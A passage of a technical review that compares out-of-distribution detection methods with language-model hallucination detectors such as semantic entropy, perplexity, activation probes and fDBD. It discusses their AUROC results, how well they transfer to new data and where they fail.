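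| Representation-based | Features of the input and of the training data | Class means and a covariance matrix, or every training feature vector | Low for Mahalanobis; higher for a nearest-neighbour search | Accepts OOD inputs whose features resemble those of ID inputs |
| Spectral | Activations or gradients; a separate diffusion model for EigenScore | Nothing for RankFeat; up to one gradient per class for GradPCA | From one matrix calculation to thousands of runs of a denoiser | The expected spectral difference between ID and OOD inputs is absent on another network |
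| Statistical tests | Scores from one or more other detectors | Scores of held-out ID inputs | The cost of the other detectors plus a comparison | Too many false alarms after covariate shift; misses whatever the underlying scores miss |

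## How the families correspond to hallucination detectors

The choice of an OOD detector depends partly on access to the model, and researchers usually sort hallucination detectors by that access. A black-box detector uses only text. A grey-box detector also uses the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and a white-box detector uses activations or attention weights. Ettori adds a fourth group, spectral detectors, which use eigenvalues. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first three groups.

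### Comparing several answers

If a language model has learned a fact, it should give roughly the same answer every time. If it is guessing, its answers tend to differ. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a black-box detector on this idea:

1. The language model writes the answer that the user wants to check.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
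3. For each sentence of the first answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 others supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's suspicion score.

If five answers support a sentence, 14 do not and one reply is unclear, the score is 14.5/20, or about 0.73. Versions that need less compute replace the judge with a small model that detects contradictions, or count how often each word occurs in the samples.

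Manakul and colleagues tested the detector on 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written about people. Annotators found 73% of the sentences at least partly false. The detector identified these with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.934, compared with 0.832 for average token probability and 0.730 for guessing.

Semantic entropy also compares sampled answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The simplest version, whose formula appears in *HalluScan* (2026), then only has to count:

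H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k

For example, a model might correctly name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C in six of ten answers and wrongly name it as KRAS G12D in the other four. The entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings of one correct answer would also give 2.30.

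Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. But the grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the detector counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Token probabilities

Perplexity needs only one answer. For an answer of T tokens, Liu and colleagues define it as

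PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A high perplexity is suspicious. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a perplexity of 1.41. If the last probability were 0.05, it would be 3.03.

Manakul and colleagues explain why token probabilities might reveal false statements. After "Lionel Messi is a", a language model will probably give "footballer" a high probability, because Messi is famous. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many occupations, so whichever one the model picks has a low probability and may well be wrong.

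Averaging token log-probabilities over a long answer can hide a single wrong word. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and each has a probability of 0.95 except an invented year, which has 0.05. Its perplexity is 1.16. A correct answer with less predictable wording, where every token has a probability of 0.8, has a perplexity of 1.25 and so looks more suspicious by this measure. Using the least likely token in each sentence instead of the average raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.832 to 0.875 for detecting false sentences, but lowered it from 0.540 to 0.505 for detecting true ones.

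### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether an answer is false. Researchers usually build one as follows:

1. They collect answers and label each one as correct or hallucinated.
2. They run each answer through the language model and save the activations of one layer, often at the last token. This gives a vector h of several thousand numbers.
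3. They fit weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for hallucinated answers and close to 0 for correct ones.
4. For a new answer, the same formula gives the suspicion score.

SAPLMA, a widely used example, replaces the linear formula with a small neural network. The extra complexity may not be necessary. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared 12 alternatives with a linear probe on three models and three data sets, and none clearly beat the probe's AUROC of 0.952. The direction from the mean of the correct answers to the mean of the hallucinated ones gave 0.834 by itself, and detection fell to chance without it. The tests used prepared pairs of factual and hallucinated text, so the figures may not carry over to answers a model writes freely.

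Some probes need no truth labels. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict the semantic entropy of an answer, which also avoids repeated sampling after training. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a dissertation on both OOD and hallucination detection, includes HaloScope, which learns from a model's unlabelled answers.

### The correspondence

Liu and colleagues point out that generating text is a series of classifications, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. Perplexity is therefore closely related to maximum softmax probability. If the model always picks the most likely token, each token's probability pₜ is the top softmax probability at that step, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities.

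| OOD family | Closest hallucination detectors | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Perplexity and token entropy (grey-box) | Output probabilities | An answer has many tokens, so the detector has to combine many scores |
| Representation-based | Probes and other activation methods (white-box) | Feature vectors | Many probes learn from labelled hallucinations |
| Spectral | Spectral detectors (white-box access) | Eigenvalues or singular values | The matrices can come from attention weights or several sampled answers |
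| None; ensembles are closest | SelfCheckGPT and count-based semantic entropy (black-box) | Disagreement between predictions | The predictions come from one network, not several |

The correspondence is loose because the OOD families group detectors by what they compute, while the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box group hallucination detectors by what the user can access. The Mahalanobis distance and RankFeat belong to different OOD families, but both would count as white-box. Semantic entropy can be black-box or grey-box. The counting version needs only the text of the sampled answers, but the implementation in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) also uses their probabilities.

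Spectral detectors need white-box access, so they don't form a separate group in a division by access. Ettori describes the hallucination detector EigenScore under both the spectral and white-box headings. His main grey-box examples, such as DetectGPT, also fit poorly, because they detect whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true.

Grouping hallucination detectors by method does not match them one-to-one with the OOD families either. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses five groups: retrieval, uncertainty, embedding, learning and self-consistency. It puts semantic entropy under uncertainty and SelfCheckGPT under self-consistency, although both compare sampled answers. Its retrieval group, which checks claims against outside documents, has no counterpart among the OOD families.

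Comparing samples has no direct counterpart for image classifiers, because sampling labels from the softmax output would only estimate probabilities that the classifier already provides. A language model can express one meaning in too many token sequences to add up all their probabilities, so detectors sample answers to estimate how likely each meaning is.

Ensembles also measure disagreement, but between networks with different weights, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Samples from one network all use the same weights, so their variation corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. A language model asked ten times to name a French city might give ten different correct answers, which would put semantic entropy at its maximum.

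Representation-based detectors and probes also differ in their training data. Most OOD detectors are fitted to normal data alone, while a typical probe needs examples of hallucinations too. One of the probes that Lee, Seo and Lim tested makes the difference easy to see. It ranks answers in the same order as

d₀(h) − d₁(h)

where d₀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the correct answers and d₁ is the distance to the mean of the hallucinated ones. The OOD detector has no second mean. If an answer's activations are extremely far from both means, with d₀ = d₁ = 1,000, the OOD detector flags it. The probe gives it the same score as an answer exactly halfway between the means. A probe of this kind can therefore miss an answer that looks nothing like its training examples.

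Fitting a detector to normal data is also harder with a language model. Liu and colleagues note that the training text is often secret and that, even when it is available, there is too much of it to compute the statistics many OOD detectors need.

### Familiar questions and false answers

An OOD detector looks for unfamiliar inputs and a hallucination detector for false answers. These are different properties, as four cases show:

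| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | Barack Obama was born in Chicago |
| Unfamiliar question | 48,317 + 26,954 = 75,271 | A little-known person was born in Portland (a wrong guess) |

An ideal OOD detector flags the bottom row, and an ideal hallucination detector flags the right-hand column. Their results differ for the false answer on Obama and the correct sum. The exact sum may never have appeared in the training data, but a model that can add will get it right. A model can also correctly answer a question about an unfamiliar document if the document is in the prompt.

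The false answer about Obama comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text, so a model may use this association even when asked where he was born. The researchers tested how common such errors are by asking LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

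LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors. Standard detectors separated correct answers from the other errors with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true.

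Some of this similarity arises because the researchers chose associated errors for their strong dependence on the subject. But the activations at the subject's name, which the researchers did not use for selection, were also about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers.

A detector can have a high overall AUROC despite this weakness. One that separated the other errors perfectly from correct answers but did no better than guessing on associated errors would still have an overall AUROC of 0.92 on these questions, because 84% of the errors are of the other kind. The mix varies with the popularity of the subject. Associated errors made up only 1% of all answers for the least popular subjects, compared with 14% of all answers, or nearly a third of the errors, for the most popular.

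Common misconceptions cause a similar problem for methods that compare samples. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors and aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Perplexity and probes can also fail. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests models trained on data with misleading correlations of different strengths. When the correlations were strong, perplexity, entropy and linear probes all had low precision.

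So the analogy works best when a model is wrong because it lacks knowledge. This may be the most common case, since semantic entropy was good at detecting all kinds of wrong answers, although it was designed to detect only some of them.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe is itself a classifier, so it can receive inputs unlike its own training data. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this problem in a paper published in September 2025, using LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B for most experiments and Phi-3.5 Mini and Mistral 7B for some.

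The main data set, RAGTruth, contains 17,790 answers in which human annotators marked hallucinations. The tasks all rely on material in the prompt: answering questions, summarizing news and describing a business from data in JSON, a structured text format. The second data set, SQuAD, has questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model answered these questions, and LLaMA-3 70B judged the answers against reference answers.

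The tests covered linear probes, random forests, SAPLMA and a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. They also covered ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of the supplied text with its use of stored knowledge. ReDeEP has settings that need tuning, though it is not a trained classifier.

Much of the detectors' apparent success on RAGTruth came from recognising the task. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, close to the 0.733 and 0.746 of ReDeEP's two versions. Within single tasks, the first version scored only 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577. A linear probe on the activations detected without error whether the prompt contained JSON, as the prompts for business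 descriptions did, so a trained detector could easily learn the same rule.

The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD | RAGTruth to SQuAD | SQuAD to RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 | – |
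| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 | – |

In the last two columns, the detectors learned from the first data set and were tested on the second, and all of them scored close to chance. With LLaMA-3 8B, the linear probe scored 0.504 in one direction and 0.537 in the other. ReDeEP's result is weak evidence about transfer, because it did just as poorly on SQuAD when tuned there. Dolly, a third data set, provides clearer evidence. On it, ReDeEP with LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings from RAGTruth.

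Detectors also transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth. For LLaMA-2 7B, linear probes were already weak on the tasks they were trained on, scoring 0.556 to 0.601, and they scored 0.446 to 0.560 on the others. A few combinations did better, such as SAPLMA trained on summaries and tested on business descriptions, which scored 0.653.

The near-chance figures may exaggerate the failure. For the linear probes and random forests, the AUROC often equals the average of the accuracies on the two classes, to three or four digits. This would happen if the researchers computed it from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Suppose two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.7 on new data and two hallucinated ones score 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 flags all four, so an AUROC computed from those decisions is 0.5, even though the scores rank the answers perfectly and a new threshold of 0.75 would separate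 them.

SAPLMA's result does not seem to have this problem. SAPLMA flagged nearly every SQuAD answer, so an AUROC computed from its decisions would have been almost exactly 0.5, not 0.552, which suggests that its ranking was in fact poor. Part of the drop may also come from the labels, because one data set marks unsupported passages and the other compares answers with a reference.

Dubanowska and colleagues do not claim that transfer is impossible, and they allow that narrower definitions of hallucination might work better. They suggest, for example, detecting whether a model knows the person or thing in question. That would bring the task much closer to OOD detection.

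### Later results on transfer

Experiments since then range from near failure to fairly good transfer. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used small sets of neurons to detect hallucinations in six subject areas. The AUROC was 0.783 within an area and 0.563 across areas. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two question-answering data sets and tested them on a third. Both its own method and a linear probe did poorly, with a clearly meaningful result on only one of the three data sets.

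The strongest contrary result comes from *TriLens* (2026), whose detector converts each layer's activations into token probabilities and uses their entropy. Over 12 transfers between four data sets, its AUROC averaged 0.848 and never fell below 0.79, compared with 0.907 without transfer. SAPLMA, an older method, averaged 0.678 in the same test, still well above chance. Entropies may transfer better than raw activations because they contain less information about a question's topic or format.

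*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also found that probes on Gemma 3 4B transferred to some extent in all six directions between three question-answering data sets. The probe trained on biomedical questions did best on its own data, with an AUROC of 0.969, but fell to 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two sets. The probe trained on trivia reached 0.868 on the biomedical questions. A probe's score on its own data is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers.

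*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on trivia did only 5 to 16 percentage points worse on two other question sets than probes trained on those sets. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) found that probes could also check text from models other than those they were trained on. This second kind of transfer involves a change in the model that generated the text, but not necessarily in the kind of question.

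*Grounding Probes* (2026) comes closest to a direct answer, since its probes were also trained on RAGTruth. They use the activations of a separate model that reads the answer. On HaluEval, another benchmark, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so sharing a task was not enough for good transfer.

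HaluEval may also be an easy test. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on it and on data sets with naturally occurring hallucinations. Every detector had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.8 on HaluEval, and one reached 0.996, but none got much above 0.7 on the natural data. Scores also depend on how the answers are labelled. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that some detectors' scores fell by as much as 45.9% when a labelling method closer to human judgement replaced word overlap with a reference answer.

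Lee, Seo and Lim offer a geometric explanation for why probes fail to transfer between data sets. In their experiments, the direction from correct to hallucinated answers differed between data sets and was sometimes nearly perpendicular. If hallucinations raise one feature in the first data set and a different feature in the second, a probe trained only on the first will score at chance on the second, even though the activations separate the answers equally well in both.

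## Out-of-distribution scores applied to language-model errors

Probes learn from labelled hallucinations, and many fail on questions unlike those they were trained on. Most OOD scores need no examples of errors, so several research groups have applied them directly to text generated by language models. Scores that measure uncertainty about the next token detect different problems from scores that measure distance from familiar text.

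### Unfamiliar documents and poor summaries

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied a model that summarized BBC news articles and another that translated English into French. Unfamiliar inputs could cause strange failures. For example, the summarizer often wrote "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN.

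The researchers compared perplexity with the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance. Because summaries have no class labels, the researchers fitted one mean and covariance matrix to the training documents and another pair to the reference summaries. Each text's feature vector was the average of its tokens' final-layer activations. For the relative distance, they subtracted the distance to a background distribution fitted to general web text.

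The table gives AUROCs for telling other documents from BBC articles. The two distances use the features of the summary that the model wrote.

| Documents | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
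| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was usually more confident about them than about BBC articles. In translation, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 over nine data sets. The relative distance of the input scored at least 0.798 on eight of them, but only 0.389 on the ninth, a set of legal texts. These texts share much of their vocabulary with the training data and were among those the model translated best, so a user would probably want to accept them.

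Detecting poor summaries is a different task from detecting unfamiliar documents. For this task, human raters graded summaries from 1 to 5, and Ren and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each score predicted the grades. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Score | BBC articles only | BBC, CNN and Daily Mail, Reddit and chats |
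|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The distance had almost no relation to summary quality on familiar articles. It became useful when the sources varied, because the summarizer did worse on unfamiliar ones. Perplexity tracked quality less well on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones, and its correlation with quality (tau) fell to 0.068 on the chat dialogues.

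Converting the two scores to percentile ranks puts them on the same scale, so they can be added. A summary with a higher perplexity than 40% of the others and a larger distance than 90% of them gets 130. A system can then decline to show the summaries with the highest sums. When the researchers removed summaries starting from the highest sum, those of Reddit stories and chats went first. All the summaries of news articles remained until about 30% of the total had been removed.

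### Each token as a classification

In a paper presented at ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted two OOD detectors, NCI and fDBD, to detect reasoning errors in language models. They treat each token in the vocabulary as a class. The last layer gives token v the logit w_v·z + b_v, where z is the feature vector, w_v is the token's weight vector and b_v is a constant. Let c be the token with the highest logit and μ the mean of the training features.

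NCI measures how well the feature vector points toward the weight vector of the top token:

NCI = w_c·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

This equals the length of w_c multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w_c and z − μ. A low value indicates uncertainty.

fDBD measures how far the feature vector would have to move before another token won. Tokens c and v tie wherever

(w_c − w_v)·z + (b_c − b_v) = 0

These points form a flat boundary in the feature space. The distance from z to the boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by ‖w_c − w_v‖. For the token with the nearest boundary, this is exactly how far z must move for that token to reach the highest logit. For other tokens it is a lower bound, because a third token might have the highest logit at that point. fDBD divides each distance by ‖z − μ‖ and averages the ratios over the alternative tokens.

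Suppose there are two features and three tokens, A, B and C, with weight vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All constants are zero and μ is the origin. For z = (4, 3), the logits are 7, 4 and 3, and z has length 5. NCI is 7/5 = 1.4. z is 3 units from the boundary with B and 4 units from the boundary with C, so fDBD is the average of 3/5 and 4/5, or 0.7.

| Feature vector | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of A | NCI | fDBD, both alternatives | fDBD, likeliest alternative |
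|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 7, 4, 3 | 0.936 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| (8, 6) | 14, 8, 6 | 0.997 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| (4.8, 1.4) | 6.2, 4.8, 1.4 | 0.797 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Doubling the feature vector raises the probability of A but leaves NCI and fDBD unchanged. With μ at the origin and no constants, NCI is the maximum logit divided by the length of the feature vector. So although both scores come from the geometry of the features, they are close to output-based scores, and neither measures how far an input lies from the training data.

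### Three changes for language models

The formulas use the mean of the training features, which is impractical to compute for a language model. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they can calculate from the last layer's weights and bias terms alone. They reason that in a well-trained classifier the mean lies near the point where the classifier is least certain. The last layer of Llama-3.2-3B has no bias terms, so all its logits are zero at the origin, and the origin replaces the mean.

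On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with the origin in place of the training mean. With a mean calculated from CSQA's training questions, its AUROC was 0.628, slightly below perplexity's 0.632. The result supports using the origin, but it doesn't show that the origin is close to the true mean, because the CSQA questions are a tiny and unusual sample of the model's training data.

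The size of the vocabulary is another problem. An image classifier may have 1,000 classes, while a language model can have more than 100,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point in a sentence. The boundaries of those tokens are far away, and including them in fDBD's average can obscure changes in the distances to the few boundaries that matter. In the example above, moving from (4, 3) to (4.8, 1.4) lowers fDBD by only 11% when the average includes both alternatives, but by more than half when it includes only the most likely one.

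Liu and colleagues therefore average over only the k most likely alternatives. This restriction had a smaller effect than the example suggests. On CSQA, the AUROC was 0.686 with k = 1, 0.692 with k = 1,000 and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. A user without labelled data for choosing k would lose little accuracy in detecting errors, as measured by AUROC, by including every token.

A detector needs one number for a whole answer, so both methods average their scores over its tokens. When the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chosen token may not be the one with the highest logit. Liu and colleagues expected this to matter little, because a model that has just written an unlikely token tends to become uncertain in the following steps, and the average reflects that. fDBD's AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 at four sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. A version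 of NCI that used the chosen token instead of the top one performed about the same.

### Results on reasoning questions

The main tests also included GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. An answer counted as a hallucination if its final letter or number was wrong, so an arithmetic slip was treated the same as an invented fact. The table gives AUROCs, with k for fDBD chosen on training questions.

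| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| Semantic entropy, 3 samples | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 3 samples | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
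| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

fDBD had the highest AUROC in every column. Its lead over perplexity ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. The AQuA figures are the least certain, because that test has only 254 questions. If half of the answers were wrong, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.03.

On Llama, maximum softmax probability came within 0.001 of NCI on CSQA. On Qwen it performed at chance, and in a further test its AUROC was exactly 0.500 on three of the four smaller Qwen-3 models. A detector that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so this baseline may have failed for a technical reason.

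The comparison with sampling methods also favours fDBD more than it should. Semantic entropy usually uses about ten samples, but this comparison uses three. With three, the version that counts answers can take only three values, depending on whether all three answers agree, two agree or none do. Liu and colleagues tried more samples for SelfCheckGPT on AQuA, but ten gave an AUROC of 0.665, hardly better than three. They argue that sampling suits reasoning poorly because two correct solutions can take different routes. A method that compared only the final answers would avoid this problem and would be a natural one to test against fDBD on multiple-choice questions.

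NCI and fDBD add about 2% to the time Llama takes to generate a token, which rises from 31.9 milliseconds without a detector to 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD. Drawing three extra samples instead would roughly quadruple the work.

The method also worked on larger models, though not uniformly. With Qwen-3-32B, fDBD had a higher AUROC than perplexity on CSQA (0.657 vs. 0.584), GSM8K (0.806 vs. 0.769) and AQuA (0.654 vs. 0.539), but NCI was slightly worse than perplexity on GSM8K, at 0.758. Within the Qwen-3 family, fDBD's AUROC on CSQA rose from 0.589 for the 0.6B model to 0.669 for the 8B model. On Mistral-7B it was 0.664, compared with 0.590 for perplexity.

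Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage can shrink on data sets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. A short answer leaves few steps to average over and contains no chain of reasoning that could reveal the model's uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and allows longer answers, NCI scored 0.682 and perplexity scored 0.638.

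### What an AUROC near 0.7 allows

An AUROC of 0.692 means that in about three of every ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the detector rates the right one as more suspicious. The share of errors a detector catches at a given threshold also depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that passes 95% of right answers would catch only about 17% of wrong ones. Catching 80% of wrong answers would also mean flagging about 55% of right ones.

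Such a detector can help a user decide which answers to check first, though it can't certify individual answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and a user discards the most suspicious fifth. Under the same assumption, accuracy among the remaining answers would be about 76% with fDBD's AUROC of 0.692, and about 74% with perplexity's 0.632. A perfect detector would raise it to 87.5%. fDBD is therefore modestly better than perplexity, but most of the errors remain.

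### Energy scores on generated text

The energy score needs only the logits, so it can be applied to language models almost unchanged, but researchers have not settled on one way to compute it. *D²HScore* (2025) averages the energy over the answer's tokens at a temperature of 0.7. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) defines it from the logits that follow the prompt. The second version can detect an unfamiliar question, but it can't depend on the answer the model then writes.

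*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits to catch wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy misses. The paper found that in some data sets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions for which all its sampled answers had the same meaning. Like semantic entropy, the method groups sampled answers by meaning, but it then averages the negative logits of the chosen tokens. If five identical answers to one question have an average logit of 25, and five identical answers to another have an average of 18, the second question gets a higher uncertainty score.

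The table compares the two methods. The Chinese questions come from a data set that is also abbreviated CSQA but is unrelated to the commonsense questions above.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, one distinct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
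| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

In the last column, semantic entropy scores 0.5 by definition. Semantic Energy does better, but it still misses most of these errors at any strict threshold. Ma and colleagues compare it only with semantic entropy, so their experiment does not show whether the level of the logits is what helps. Perplexity also gives different scores to two questions that each have a single distinct answer.

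*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) detects errors by comparing two energies that should in theory be equal. The first comes from the logit of the chosen token, and the second from all the logits at the next step. Both describe the text up to and including the chosen token. The paper calls the difference between them "spilled energy" and reports that larger spills go with factual errors. On nine benchmarks, the method was competitive with other detectors and needed no trained probe.

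Ordinary training does not force the two energies to match, though, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. The theory suggests the spill as a possible signal of errors, but whether it tracks them has to be tested on each model.

### Mahalanobis distances on hallucinations

The Mahalanobis distance does much worse than the output-based scores. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models. The tasks were RAGTruth, short factual questions, long answers about Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that don't exist, where the model should decline to answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

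| Score | RAGTruth | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity and Mahalanobis ranks, averaged | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

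The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one and so need not have unusual features. This fits the earlier finding that distance had almost no relation to summary quality on BBC articles. Here too, the test questions come from the same source as the questions used to fit the distance, so there are no unfamiliar inputs to detect.

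Under that explanation, the AUROC would be near 0.5, but it was 0.27. On RAGTruth, hallucinated answers tended to lie closer to the mean than correct ones. Length may be part of the reason. Longer answers contained more hallucinations, and with Llama-2 13B the rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. The feature vector is an average over an answer's tokens, and averages over more tokens vary less, so long answers would lie nearer the mean. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the distance also had an AUROC below 0.5 on the long-answer task, where the number of tokens did not help predict errors.

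The test may also understate how well the Mahalanobis distance can work. Agnimo and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 examples per task, but a feature vector in the 7B models has 4,096 numbers. A covariance matrix estimated from so few examples has no ordinary inverse, so the distance depends on how the software handles this. The training examples also all end up at about the same distance from the mean, so percentile ranks based on them carry little information. This may be why averaging the two ranks gave the same AUROCs as perplexity alone, although a similar combination helped Ren and colleagues, whose summarization experiment used 10,000 training examples.

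No score was reliable on every task. The rankings of the 46 scores were almost unrelated from one task to another, with a Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13. They were more consistent across models, with a tau of 0.30 to 0.71.

### Combining scores by multiple testing

When the best score depends on the task, several scores can be combined. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli applied the multiple-testing procedure for OOD detectors to four hallucination scores. Each score compares 20 sampled answers to the same question. Two are versions of semantic entropy. The other two are lexical similarity, which measures how many words the answers share, and the eigenvalue score, which summarizes how similar their meanings are.

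The procedure needs normal inputs to compute its p-values. Li and colleagues used 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly, and identifying these requires reference answers. Unlike the OOD version, their version doesn't use hidden layers, so it also works on models available only through a company's interface.

The experiments tested four models on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and on TriviaQA. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations detected at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

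| Score | CoQA, average | TriviaQA, average | Lowest of the eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 53.3 | 81.0 | 50.5 |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 65.7 | 85.0 | 56.3 |
| Lexical similarity | 61.8 | 44.3 | 29.6 |
| Eigenvalue score | 64.4 | 86.4 | 61.1 |
| All four combined | 65.4 | 86.7 | 57.2 |

The combination protects users from choosing a bad score, such as lexical similarity on TriviaQA. But the eigenvalue score alone did almost as well on average, and its worst result was better. Combining helped more when the researchers mixed the two data sets and used 3,000 correctly answered questions. The combination then detected about 3 percentage points more hallucinations than the best single score on three models, but about 3 points fewer on Mistral-7B.

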